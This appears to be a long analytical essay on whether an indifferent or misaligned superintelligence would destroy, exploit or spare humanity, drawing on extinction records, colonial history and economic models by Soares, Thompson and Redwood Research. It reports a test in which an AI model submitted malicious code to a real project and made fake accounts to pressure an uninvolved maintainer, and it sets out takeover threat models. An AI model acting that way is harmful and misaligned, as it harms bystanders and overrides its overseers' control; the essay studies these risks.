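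Introduced species rank at or near the top among the causes of recorded extinctions. This order differs from the IPBES ranking because IPBES ranked the pressures behind the overall decline of nature, whereas a list of extinctions includes only extinct species, most of which lived on islands. Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal extinctions from the past 500 years, as described in Stolte's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025). The usual cause on islands was an introduced species such as rats, pigs or goats, while on continents it was habitat loss, which is also the main threat to species alive today. Nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, and three quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025).

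Saban and Wiens also found that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) peaked about a century ago and have declined since. They found no sign that climate change had increased extinctions in the past 200 years. Wiens warned against taking comfort from these findings, because the causes of extinction are changing and past losses are a poor guide to which groups are in danger now.

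*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) counts 989 recorded species extinctions, equal to only about 0.6% of the 163,022 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed. The paper also reports that birds and mammals had lost 1.6% of their genera (groups of closely related species), while ray-finned fish had lost 0.08%.

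These counts are far from complete. The IUCN has assessed only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species. Even for birds, which are better studied than almost any other group, Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate that people wiped out more than 750 island species that left no record, about one and a half times the number of known losses.

Starting the count in 1500 also leaves out most of the large animals that died out. Nearly two thirds of the genera of land vertebrates weighing over 44 kilograms had disappeared by the end of the last ice age, 11,700 years ago. Researchers still dispute how much of this loss people caused and how much was due to a changing climate, but Hatfield, Allen and colleagues treat it as the start of the human era of extinction in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* They judge that the losses since then fall far short of those from the asteroid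 that ended the age of the dinosaurs and killed an estimated 76% of species. But the human era has probably already surpassed most other extinction events of the past 66 million years.

Mammals as a whole fared better than the largest species. At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500, and about 5,700 remain, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that land vertebrate species living only on islands were ten times as likely as other land vertebrates to have gone extinct since 1500.

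| Group | Period | Share lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed insect genera | Since 1500 | 0.16% | Wiens and Saban |
| Land vertebrate species not limited to islands | Since 1500 | 0.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| All assessed species | Since 1500 | About 0.6% | Wiens and Saban |
| Land vertebrate species found only on islands | Since 1500 | 3.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mammal species | Past 126,000 years | About 6% | *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* |
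| Genera of land vertebrates over 44 kg | Up to 11,700 years ago | Nearly two thirds | Hatfield and colleagues |
| Native land birds of Hawaii | Since people arrived | About 70% | Matthews and colleagues |

### The case for optimism

Some people argue from the natural world that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could destroy or subjugate us but probably wouldn't. They say that agents with conflicting goals share the world all the time, and mostly help, avoid or ignore one another.

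Mutual benefit can arise even between a predator and its potential prey. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves leave alone. The leading explanation is that the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys, and the monkeys get some protection from other predators. People are far stronger than bees and could try to exterminate them, but they need bees for pollination. An AI that wanted to collect a rare orchid might likewise find it cheaper to employ people than to build a fleet of orchid-hunting robots. It might also keep people around in case they became useful later. Optimists admit that some of these arrangements would look like domestication, but they don't think that has to be a catastrophe. They point to pet cats, which no longer have to search for food.

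Parties that can hurt each other often avoid each other. Swimmers and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but people would rather swim somewhere else than try to wipe out the jellyfish. Destroying an opponent also tends to get harder the longer it goes on, because the survivors adapt and fight back. Criminal gangs and rival companies therefore often look for new markets instead of trying to destroy each other. An AI that was short of energy might develop a new source, or share the existing supply to avoid a long conflict.

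Indifference is the most common relationship between stronger and weaker species. People pay no attention to most plankton, and an AI trying to master the board game Go might pay as little to us. Optimists concede that whether this indifference is harmless depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to reshape the Earth into a perfect sphere would kill people without meaning them harm.

Optimists argue that even if a superintelligence could destroy people much more easily than people can destroy jellyfish, its capability would also make the alternatives easier. If people invented a device that could kill whole shoals of jellyfish at once, the same technology might let each diver deal with the few jellyfish in her way, and then nobody would have a reason to kill the rest. Greater intelligence also helps with finding useful trades and explaining them to the other side, and Grace considers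 difficulty communicating the main obstacle to trading with ants. So optimists see no reason to think that greater capability alone would make catastrophe more likely.

### Does capability leave the odds unchanged?

The answer depends on whether the weaker party has anything worth taking. Let E be the cost of eliminating it and A the cost of avoiding it, and suppose that greater capability divides both by k. Let V be the value of the land and other resources that elimination would free up, and M the value of whatever the weaker party supplies. A stronger party that cares only about these costs and benefits will choose elimination if

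$$\frac{E}{k} + M < \frac{A}{k} + V \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{E-A}{k} < V - M$$

If V and M are both zero, k makes no difference and the optimists are right. Jellyfish come close to this case, since hardly anyone wants the water they live in. But suppose that elimination costs 1,000, avoidance costs 100, and the weaker party supplies nothing but occupies land worth 5. At first, elimination costs far more than it gains. Once greater capability has cut both costs 200-fold, to 5 and 0.5, elimination becomes slightly cheaper than avoidance because the value of the land offsets its cost. As k grows further, both costs become negligible, and the choice depends on whether the weaker party is worth more than what it occupies.

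V might also fall, as an optimist could argue, because a more capable AI could get its energy and materials elsewhere. But this needs a separate argument, since it doesn't follow from avoidance getting easier. The examples of gangs and companies give the optimist little support either, because they usually involve rivals of roughly similar strength.

### Which species to count

The claim that catastrophe is rare also depends on which species are counted. In the table above, the share lost ranges from 0.16% to about 70%. Including every species of plankton would lower the overall share, but mostly by adding species whose needs have little to do with ours. Their survival shows that a stronger party often ignores species that aren't in its way, but it isn't evidence about what happens to species that are.

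Humans resemble the hardest-hit groups in some ways. Most adults weigh more than 44 kilograms, and humans breed slowly and live on land that a stronger party might want. Larger species were at higher risk among the island birds and mammals that Zhang and colleagues studied. The IUCN classes nearly all primates found only on islands as threatened.

In other respects people look unusually safe. The most reliable predictors of risk in the same study were a small geographic range and a narrow choice of habitats, whereas people live on every continent and number more than eight billion. They can also negotiate and organise a defence, which mammoths could not. Nobody knows how to weigh these features against each other, but the spread of percentages in the table undermines the inference that we would probably survive because most species did.

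### More capability, more change

Extinction counts also don't show how much a capable actor takes from species that survive. *Circling the drain* reports that people have altered about 70% of the land on which plants could grow. It puts the total weight of vertebrates at some 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, when there were about 4 million people. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tons, of which domesticated animals made up 76%, people 23% and wildlife about 1%. These figures, which leave out birds and amphibians, among others, imply that the weight of wild animals fell by more than nine tenths. Fewer than 700 vertebrate species were recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years of that period, so most wild vertebrate species have survived, though with far less room.

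As people became more capable, they put species at risk that had been fairly safe before. Early hunters could kill large animals, sailors later brought rats to remote islands, and industrial societies can now clear whole forests and warm the climate.

Recorded extinctions peaked about a century ago, even though human power has grown greatly since then. They declined partly because many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct, and partly because people now work to save the rest. Some extinctions from recent habitat destruction may also be still to come. The decline is evidence against the idea that more power always means more extinctions, but it is weaker evidence about a stronger party that has no wish to save anyone.

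A large range has protected species so far because people have usually changed one place at a time. When farmers drained a marsh, a bird that also lived in a thousand other marshes lost very little. A large range would give much less protection against an actor that could change the temperature or the air everywhere at once. People would be vulnerable too, because they also need tolerable temperatures and breathable air.

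## How an indifferent actor harms weaker ones

People who build a road rarely have anything against the beetles in its path. They will move the road to avoid a bog or a steep hill, but they give the beetles' welfare no weight, so the number that will die doesn't affect the route they choose. Leaving the beetles alone would be a different policy, because it would sometimes mean moving the road to spare them.

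An indifferent actor won't use any resources to harm a weaker party or to avoid harming it. The amount of harm it does depends on its other activities and their scale.

### Harm without malice

A powerful actor may use up a resource that a weaker party needs to survive. A town that pumps water from deep underground can dry up a farmer's well twenty kilometres away without anyone in the town knowing that the farm exists. This is ordinary competition for a resource, and the town wins because it has deeper wells and stronger pumps.

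The stronger party may also want to use the weaker one as material. Nineteenth-century whalers killed whales for lamp oil, not out of hostility. A creature in this position is no safer for needing little or eating food that nobody else wants, because the stronger party wants its body.

A stronger party can also harm a weaker one without taking anything from it, by ruining the surroundings it needs. The owners of a hydroelectric dam don't want the salmon or their food, but the dam keeps the fish from reaching the streams where they spawn. People are vulnerable to this kind of harm because machines can work in a far wider range of conditions than people can live in.

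Sometimes a stronger party acts against a weaker one to remove a future threat. It pays close attention to what the weaker party might do but still doesn't care how that party fares. A gardener, for example, pulls up bindweed seedlings before they touch the roses. A group that lives far away on resources nobody else wants could still be a target if it might one day build a dangerous weapon. But the stronger party only needs to take away the group's ability to build the weapon, which may not require killing anyone.

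### Soares's argument

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that is entirely indifferent to people and could pursue its goals better with more resources. He wrote the essay partly in reply to Grace's piece on trading with ants. He begins with the energy stored in plants and animals, recalling from an old calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight brings there in a day. An AI could use that energy to think or build faster. If it wanted to reach distant galaxies, even a small head start would help, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

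One objection is that space offers far more energy. According to Soares, the Sun gives off about as much energy in 40 microseconds as all the living things on land contain.

Soares replies that an AI that wanted the Sun's energy might surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would then freeze in the dark. People would die even though the AI had taken nothing from Earth. He also replies that the AI can harvest both Earth and space. Even if the Sun holds more energy than the biosphere, the AI would still gain by harvesting the biosphere if this yielded more energy than it used, just as a millionaire may bend down for a coin that is worth the effort.

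Soares also argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure safe against whatever they built next, or to watch them closely enough to stop every attempt.

This last step is weaker than the rest. An AI that could kill everyone could presumably also destroy the factories that make advanced chips, and without those nobody could build a rival for a long time. One reader replied to Soares that even assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. A completely indifferent AI might still prefer the option that used fewer resources, but it isn't obvious that hunting down every last person would use fewer than guarding them.

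The motive to kill people is probably strongest in an AI that is only slightly ahead of them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that less powerful AIs would kill a larger share of people. Such AIs would be less confident of winning, or of staying in power afterwards, while most people were still alive.

Soares tries to explain why an AI that didn't care about people at all would kill them. He says several times that the essay isn't meant to show that AI will be this indifferent. He does believe it will be, because he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. His critics mostly attack that belief.

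### The argument as mathematics

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn the argument into a set of theorems. They dispute the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. The agent sends resources to different regions, and its actions there may use resources up or produce more of them. It judges the result by adding up a score for the final state of every region:

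$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region and the agent has a plan that would use some resources, replace them all and leave a surplus. Building solar panels is one example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the surplus would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves taking resources from the people's region.

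The theorem holds because a strategy that extracts nothing from the region can't be the best one. The region's score never changes, and adding the extraction plan would raise the score elsewhere. The theorem's only assumption about what the agent wants in the other regions is that more resources would help the agent get more of it.

For example, suppose an agent has 10,000 units of energy from asteroids, and each unit lets it make one more of whatever it values. A valley where people live contains another 100 units, which would cost 30 units to collect. If the agent harvests the valley, it ends up with 10,070 units, so it does, even though the valley adds less than 1% to its total. If collection cost 120 units, the agent would end up with only 9,980, so it would leave the valley alone. Writing y for the yield and c for the collection cost, an indifferent agent harvests the valley whenever

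$$y - c > 0$$

A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the valley. If the valley's condition can change the agent's score by at most v, the agent still extracts resources whenever the net yield, y − c, is greater than v. The net yield in the example is 70, so an agent that valued an untouched valley at 50 would harvest it, but one that valued it at 80 would not.

However, an agent's concern for a region may not help the people in it if the agent wants something there that they don't. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a cell to gain a unit of energy, which permanently scrambles the cell, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't value the 1s in some region, and there are enough 0s to convert elsewhere, it burns every cell in that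 region except perhaps one. If it does value them, it burns or converts cells until the region has at most one 0 left. Inhabitants who liked the pattern 0110 would lose it in both cases.

The claim that an agent need not choose between Earth and space assumes that the agent can take as many steps as it likes and cares only about the final outcome. The theorems apply only if the extraction plan can run on resources that the agent isn't using for something better. An AI with a limited number of machines would first send them wherever they could collect the most resources, which might well be the asteroids. But the agent in the model can always come back for what it left behind. Richer sources elsewhere could therefore delay the harm to people, perhaps for a long time, but would not make them safe.

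The model also assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems have to rely on approximations, and that their theorems don't show when such a system would start stripping regions of resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly finds some truth in the broader idea that power is useful for almost any goal, but thinks it might be of limited use for prediction.

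Tests provide some evidence of how existing AI systems treat bystanders. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may explain their lower rates.

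### When indifference is harmless

An indifferent actor has no reason to take a weaker party's land or the material in its members' bodies when collecting them would use more resources than it would yield. Similarly, nobody collects the gold in seawater, because extracting it would cost far more than the gold is worth. The weaker party may also be safe because the stronger one does very little. A hermit can be indifferent to the village below him without the villagers noticing. Distance helps too, since a mine on the far side of the Moon wouldn't pollute anyone's river.

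All of these protections weaken as the stronger party becomes more capable, because it can act with less effort and reach farther. An AI would start out on Earth, so distance would protect people only once the AI had moved its industry elsewhere.

A goal that is easy to satisfy offers more reliable protection than a limit on what the AI can do, because it limits what the AI wants. An AI that wanted one warehouse full of paperclips would have no use for the biosphere once the warehouse was full. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed agents that accept any plan that meets a certain standard instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be enough, since such an agent might meet the standard by building a second, more ambitious AI to do the job. The AI with the warehouse might also want to be as certain as possible that nobody would ever empty it, so it could keep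 adding walls and guards indefinitely.

### Why industrial growth gets the most attention

If an AI takeover killed most people, the cause might well be the factories and power stations the AI built. This possibility gets the most discussion because it assumes little about the AI, which needn't hate people, fear them or want the material in their bodies. Almost any ambitious goal requires more energy and machines, and an AI whose robots could build more robots might expand very quickly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, finds this more plausible than the AI building a Dyson sphere, and writes in his reply to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is also much more important.

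Heat alone would eventually be enough. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer. If P is the heat that industry adds and S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature in kelvins is roughly

$$T \approx 288\left(1 + \frac{P}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

People now use about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so the direct effect of the heat from energy use is tiny. If people used 600 times as much energy, this heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would rise by about 7°C. At 6,000 times as much, it would equal the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would rise from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. These figures exclude the effect of extra water vapour in the air, which would trap still more heat.

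A 6,000-fold increase in energy use takes fewer than thirteen doublings. That would take more than four centuries at 2% growth a year, but less than thirteen years if energy use doubled every year. Most of the warming would come in the last three or so doublings, so there might not be much warning. This assumes the energy comes from nuclear power or from collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground add far less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land.

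Redwood Research expects that AIs with complete power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. This expansion might, for example, boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for energy or material. Redwood's estimates for misaligned takeover in general are much lower, because it thinks AIs will probably have at least a slight motive to spare people and that doing so would take few resources. Given such a takeover, it estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. It estimates a 4% chance of extinction caused by AIs that actively want people dead. Redwood describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so these numbers are rough guesses.

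Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they disliked change. But if several AIs held power and even one wanted rapid growth, that growth would go ahead unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought to stop it. Competition would make restraint harder, since any AI that slowed down for the sake of people could fall behind its rivals.

### The Americas after 1492

The population collapse in the Americas after Europeans arrived may be the largest human example of side-effect harm, though historians disagree about how much of it was a side effect. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. The middle half of their results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million were left, a decline of about 90%.

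The figure for 1600 rests on less evidence than the one for 1492. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates for the period after the first epidemics, so they took the median of earlier figures for the whole hemisphere. Other studies had put the loss between 31% and 96%, partly because they started from very different population figures.

Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause. Europeans and enslaved Africans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases that Indigenous Americans had never encountered. The diseases often travelled ahead of the explorers, so they reached some communities before any European did. A new disease commonly killed about 30% of a population. If eight diseases arrived one after another and each killed 30% of those still alive, the share of people left would be

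$$0.7^8 \approx 0.06$$

which is a loss of about 94%. Disease could therefore account for the whole collapse, provided that the population didn't recover between outbreaks. But the epidemics were spread over more than a century, and people who survive a plague usually go on to have children. Europe lost between 30% and 50% of its people to the Black Death in the fourteenth century, and its population later grew back.

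Epidemics devastated the Indigenous population of the Americas, and conquest helps to explain why it failed to recover. Colonists killed people in war, enslaved them and forced them to move. Crops failed and the sick went without care because too few healthy people were left, and birth rates fell. These conditions also made the diseases deadlier.

Historians have not managed to separate the two causes. Jones, in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), objects to the common claim that Indigenous people died because they had "no immunity". That phrase could mean that they lacked protective genes, that they hadn't caught the diseases as children, or that hunger and exhaustion under colonial rule had weakened their bodies. Only the last would make the colonists responsible for the vulnerability. Jones thinks we probably can't know what share of the deaths was due to a lack of earlier exposure. He finds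 much clearer evidence that each population's fate depended on its living conditions, and he suggests that poverty and social stress may have caused these epidemics as they cause others. Ricardo Waizbort combines the explanations, treating epidemics as distant causes and Spanish violence and the destruction of livelihoods as immediate ones.

The dispute is also about blame. Jones quotes the historian David Stannard, who complained that writers who focus on disease make the deaths of tens of millions of people look inadvertent. Some colonists were pleased by the deaths even where they had not intended them. John Smith, an early leader of the English colony in Virginia, thought God had provided the country for the English by destroying its inhabitants with plague.

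The epidemics are an imperfect model for AI, because sixteenth-century Europeans didn't know what caused disease and could have prevented only some of the deaths. A superintelligence would understand how its power stations were affecting the air and the oceans. If people died as a side effect, it would be because the AI had not thought saving them was worth the effort.

Forced labour is a less clear case of indifference, because Spanish settlers had a financial reason to keep their workers alive. They lived off Indigenous labour in mines and fields and lost money when workers died. They still worked people to death, and the Indigenous population collapsed.

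## When the stronger party profits from the weaker one's work

A party that lives off another's output loses that output if it kills the producer, as the Spanish settlers did when they worked people to death. It therefore has a reason to keep the producer alive even if it doesn't care about the producer's welfare. A beekeeper who is indifferent to bees will still leave them enough honey for the winter.

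The stronger party has more reason to keep the weaker one alive when the weaker one's output is worth more, when the stronger party expects to collect it for longer, and when nothing else could supply it. A settler who hoped to get rich in a few years and sail home gained little from keeping his workers alive for longer than that.

### Land and labour in colonial history

How conquered people fared depended heavily on what colonists wanted from them. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) compares Native people and enslaved Black people in the American South. White settlers in the early nineteenth century wanted the land of the Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws but had no use for the people living on it. The United States forced about 70,000 of them out, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people into the region to work the soil. Because enslaved people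 were valuable property, slaveholders preserved their population "carefully—albeit not kindly", in Wolfe's words, and it kept growing even after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808.

Colonial rulers sometimes wanted the labour of the people they had conquered. The Spanish in the Andes, for example, relied on Indigenous miners to dig silver. Indigenous people are still a large share of the population in Bolivia and Peru, but a very small share in the United States. The demand for labour can't explain the whole difference, since the Andes had a much denser population to begin with. The Indigenous population of the Andes also fell steeply under Spanish rule.

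According to Wolfe, settlers usually tried to make Native people work for them at first but soon gave up and brought in workers from elsewhere. Native workers could escape to friends and relatives nearby, and many died of the settlers' diseases. It also made little sense for settlers to depend on people they were trying to displace. He considers the Andean mines an exception to this pattern.

This had little to do with how well Native people worked. Colonists in Fiji called Fijians unfit for labour and brought in South Asians to replace them, while planters in Queensland shipped in Fijians to cut sugar cane rather than rely on local Aboriginal people. Being capable may therefore give a worker no protection if the stronger party can find someone easier to control.

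People kept alive because their work was useful have included serfs and slaves. A medieval lord lost income if his serfs starved, and lords in much of Europe kept peasants alive and tied to the land for centuries. Slaveholders had a similar motive, but it protected enslaved people less where replacing them was cheap. On most Caribbean sugar islands, as long as ships kept bringing new captives, owners could work enslaved people to death and still make a profit, and deaths outnumbered births.

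### Natural resources and mass killing

Modern governments can also face a choice between keeping a group's labour and keeping the wealth they would have to share with that group. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models the decision to kill civilians as a calculation of gains and losses. The model predicts that mass killings are most likely in countries that earn a lot from natural resources, have a polarised population, face institutional limits on how they share the resource income, and have low labour productivity.

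To see how these factors could work together, suppose a country has two groups of a million people each, and the law divides its $1 billion in yearly oil income equally per person. The stronger group receives $500 million. If it wiped out the other group, it would receive the other $500 million too, but it would lose what it had gained from the victims' work through taxes and trade. The killing would leave the stronger group poorer if those gains had been worth $800 million a year, but richer if they had been worth only $200 million. If the stronger group could keep all the oil money anyway, killing would bring it no more oil money, which is why requiring equal sharing can make matters worse.

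Esteban and his co-authors tested their predictions on data about countries and individual ethnic groups. The results confirmed the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds, along with other key factors in the model. But such data can't show that the killers reasoned this way. Countries with low labour productivity also tend to be poor and have weak courts, which might make killings more likely for other reasons.

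The same argument gives us reason to worry about AI. An AI that wanted Earth's energy and metals but had little use for human labour would be in much the same position as a government with rich oil fields and unproductive subjects.

### Bandits who stay

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explains why a ruler who cares only about his own income might still protect the people he robs. Olson distinguishes roving bandits from stationary ones. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, because anything he left behind would go to the next bandit. People who expect this have no reason to produce much, so there is soon little left for anyone. A stationary bandit controls one territory and takes a regular share, which he calls a tax. He profits when the territory becomes more productive, so he has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in it.

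Suppose a valley produces 100 cartloads of grain when there is no tax, and one cartload less for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes 80% of the harvest gets 80% of 20 cartloads, or 16. If he takes 50%, he gets 25, the most that any rate can bring in. He also gains from keeping the peace and building irrigation ditches, since half of any extra grain is his. A ditch that takes 5 cartloads of his grain to build is worth building if it adds more than 10 to the harvest.

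The farmers are much better off with this ruler than with roving bandits, but they keep only 25 of the 100 cartloads they could have had without a tax. According to AcaWiki's summary of Olson's article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a stationary bandit takes a very large share, and takes more as his time horizon shortens. Wars and succession disputes often give autocrats short horizons.

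Olson argues that a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in during his rule. If an orchard is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years would collect 160, so he leaves it alone. One who expects to last ten years would collect only 80, so he seizes it.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. Both had firm control of their countries, so on Olson's account they had good reason to protect the farmers who fed them. Yet their policies led to famines that killed millions of those farmers. They wanted to remake society and crush resistance, and were willing to lose a great deal of output to do it. An AI that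 profited from human work might likewise care more about its security or some project of its own than about the income.

### Thompson's model

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to AI. Thompson imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own. Thompson considers four situations, starting with the one in which people have the most power.

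At first, people can still punish the AI for stealing, perhaps by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most if it steals the zinc and nobody responds, less if it buys the zinc, and least if people take the zinc back and punish it. So it will buy the zinc if it expects to be punished, which it will expect only if people would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with the theft. If they would lose 4 by punishing it, they will respond to a theft that loses them 10 but not to one that loses them 3. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. But his game has only one round, and over many rounds an AI could take a great deal through thefts that were each too small to punish, unless people punished small thefts to discourage later ones.

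Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control other regions. If the local AI seizes all the zinc, people move part of their production to a rival's region and never bring it back. The AI can instead "skim", taking little enough that they stay. A patient enough AI prefers to skim, because it would lose too much future zinc if people left. Thompson calls this competition a "market for theft". It protects people only if the rival would take less than the local AI does. Thompson assumes this, suggesting that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs agreed not to compete for people, moving would not help.

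In the next situation, people have nowhere to go. The AI can seize everything they have, or it can tax them and leave enough that they still have a reason to produce. If it seizes everything, it gains S that year. After that, people produce much less, and the AI gets only s a year. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year, where T is less than S but more than s.

The choice depends on the AI's patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A gain of 1 next year is worth δ to the AI today, and a gain of 1 the year after is worth δ². Taxing people forever is therefore worth

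$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

If the AI seizes everything now, it gets S at once and s in every later year, which is worth

$$S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging this gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

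The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing, and the denominator is how much its income would fall after a seizure.

Suppose that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI will then tax people rather than seize what they have if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67, which means it values a gain next year at two thirds or more of the same gain today. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, but with a factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

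In this model, people are safer the less they would produce after a seizure. If s were 30 instead of 10, perhaps because the AI could force people to work, the minimum discount factor would rise to 0.86.

Thompson thinks that a superintelligence would probably be patient enough. It could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence would lie in the future. He expects it to behave as a "rational autocrat" that might even set a fixed limit on the taxes it collects if that led people to produce more. He also argues that a patient AI would pollute less if pollution reduced the human output it wanted to tax. This would give an AI a selfish reason to limit the side effects of its industry, but only those that made people less productive.

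### Why a long-lived AI might still be impatient

An AI could expect to exist for millions of years and still prefer zinc now to zinc later, because it could use the zinc to grow. If its industry grew by a fraction g each year, one unit of zinc today would be worth 1 + g units next year, and its discount factor could be no higher than

$$\frac{1}{1+g}$$

With a threshold of 0.67, the AI would seize everything if its industry grew by more than 50% a year. If the industry doubled every year, the discount factor would be at most 0.5. Growth that fast could not continue forever, and the AI might prefer taxes to seizure once growth slowed, but by then it might already have taken everything.

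An AI might also doubt that it would stay in power. If it thought there was a 40% chance each year that a rival or a newer AI would replace it, its discount factor for next year's taxes would be at most 0.6, and it would act like Olson's ruler who expects a short reign. Thompson's argument from lifespan therefore works best for an AI that has no rivals and has finished growing, but such an AI may also have the least need for zinc from humans.

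### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people. This might happen if there were many AIs and none could count on controlling the same people for long. Unlike a patient ruler, the AI would have no future taxes to protect, so one might expect it to take everything.

Thompson answers that the AI can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet. He borrows the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. Because the AI would take any large surplus, people produce only enough for themselves, which leaves it almost nothing to steal. The AI can then either ignore them or pay them in advance to produce more. If they take the payment and produce nothing, the AI takes back what it can, so they do better by producing what they promised.

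Let E be what the AI gains from the trade and I what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. The zinc arrives only in the second of two stages, so its value to the AI today is βE, where β is the discount factor between the stages. The AI pays in advance if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

If the trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI will trade only if β is at least 0.8. If β is lower, the AI leaves people alone and they live at subsistence level.

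By the model's own payoffs, people get their best possible result from an AI that pays in advance and a loss from a patient AI that taxes them, although Thompson writes that they are worse off here than under the patient AI. They do better with an AI that has no long-term interest in them because, in the model, it can take only goods that already exist. Thompson gives it no option to capture people and force them to produce more, as slaveholders did when workers did not want to supply a surplus. Everyone would also have to avoid building up a surplus, because if some farmers built one up, the AI could rob them.

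Thompson discusses slavery as a version of the situation in which the AI has a long-term interest in people's output. He argues that a patient owner would give people food, healthcare and education if this increased what they produced, and that self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". But self-interest protects people only from cruelty that doesn't benefit the owner. Slaveholders also had a long-term interest in output, and they used a great deal of cruelty because it made people work harder and discouraged escape.

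### Whether human output would be worth having

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. His model also requires that people's output be worth more to the AI than whatever it could get by replacing them.

The formula for taxing over seizing doesn't show when this condition fails. If S, T and s all became a million times smaller, the threshold would still be 0.67. A patient AI in the model would go on taxing people even if they produced only a teaspoon of zinc a year, because keeping them uses none of its resources. Real people take up land and other resources. If the AI could earn more from those than it collects in tax, it would be better off without the people, leaving aside the expense of getting rid of them. Settlers in the American South made a similar judgement about Native people,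 whose land they valued far more than any labour they expected to get from them.

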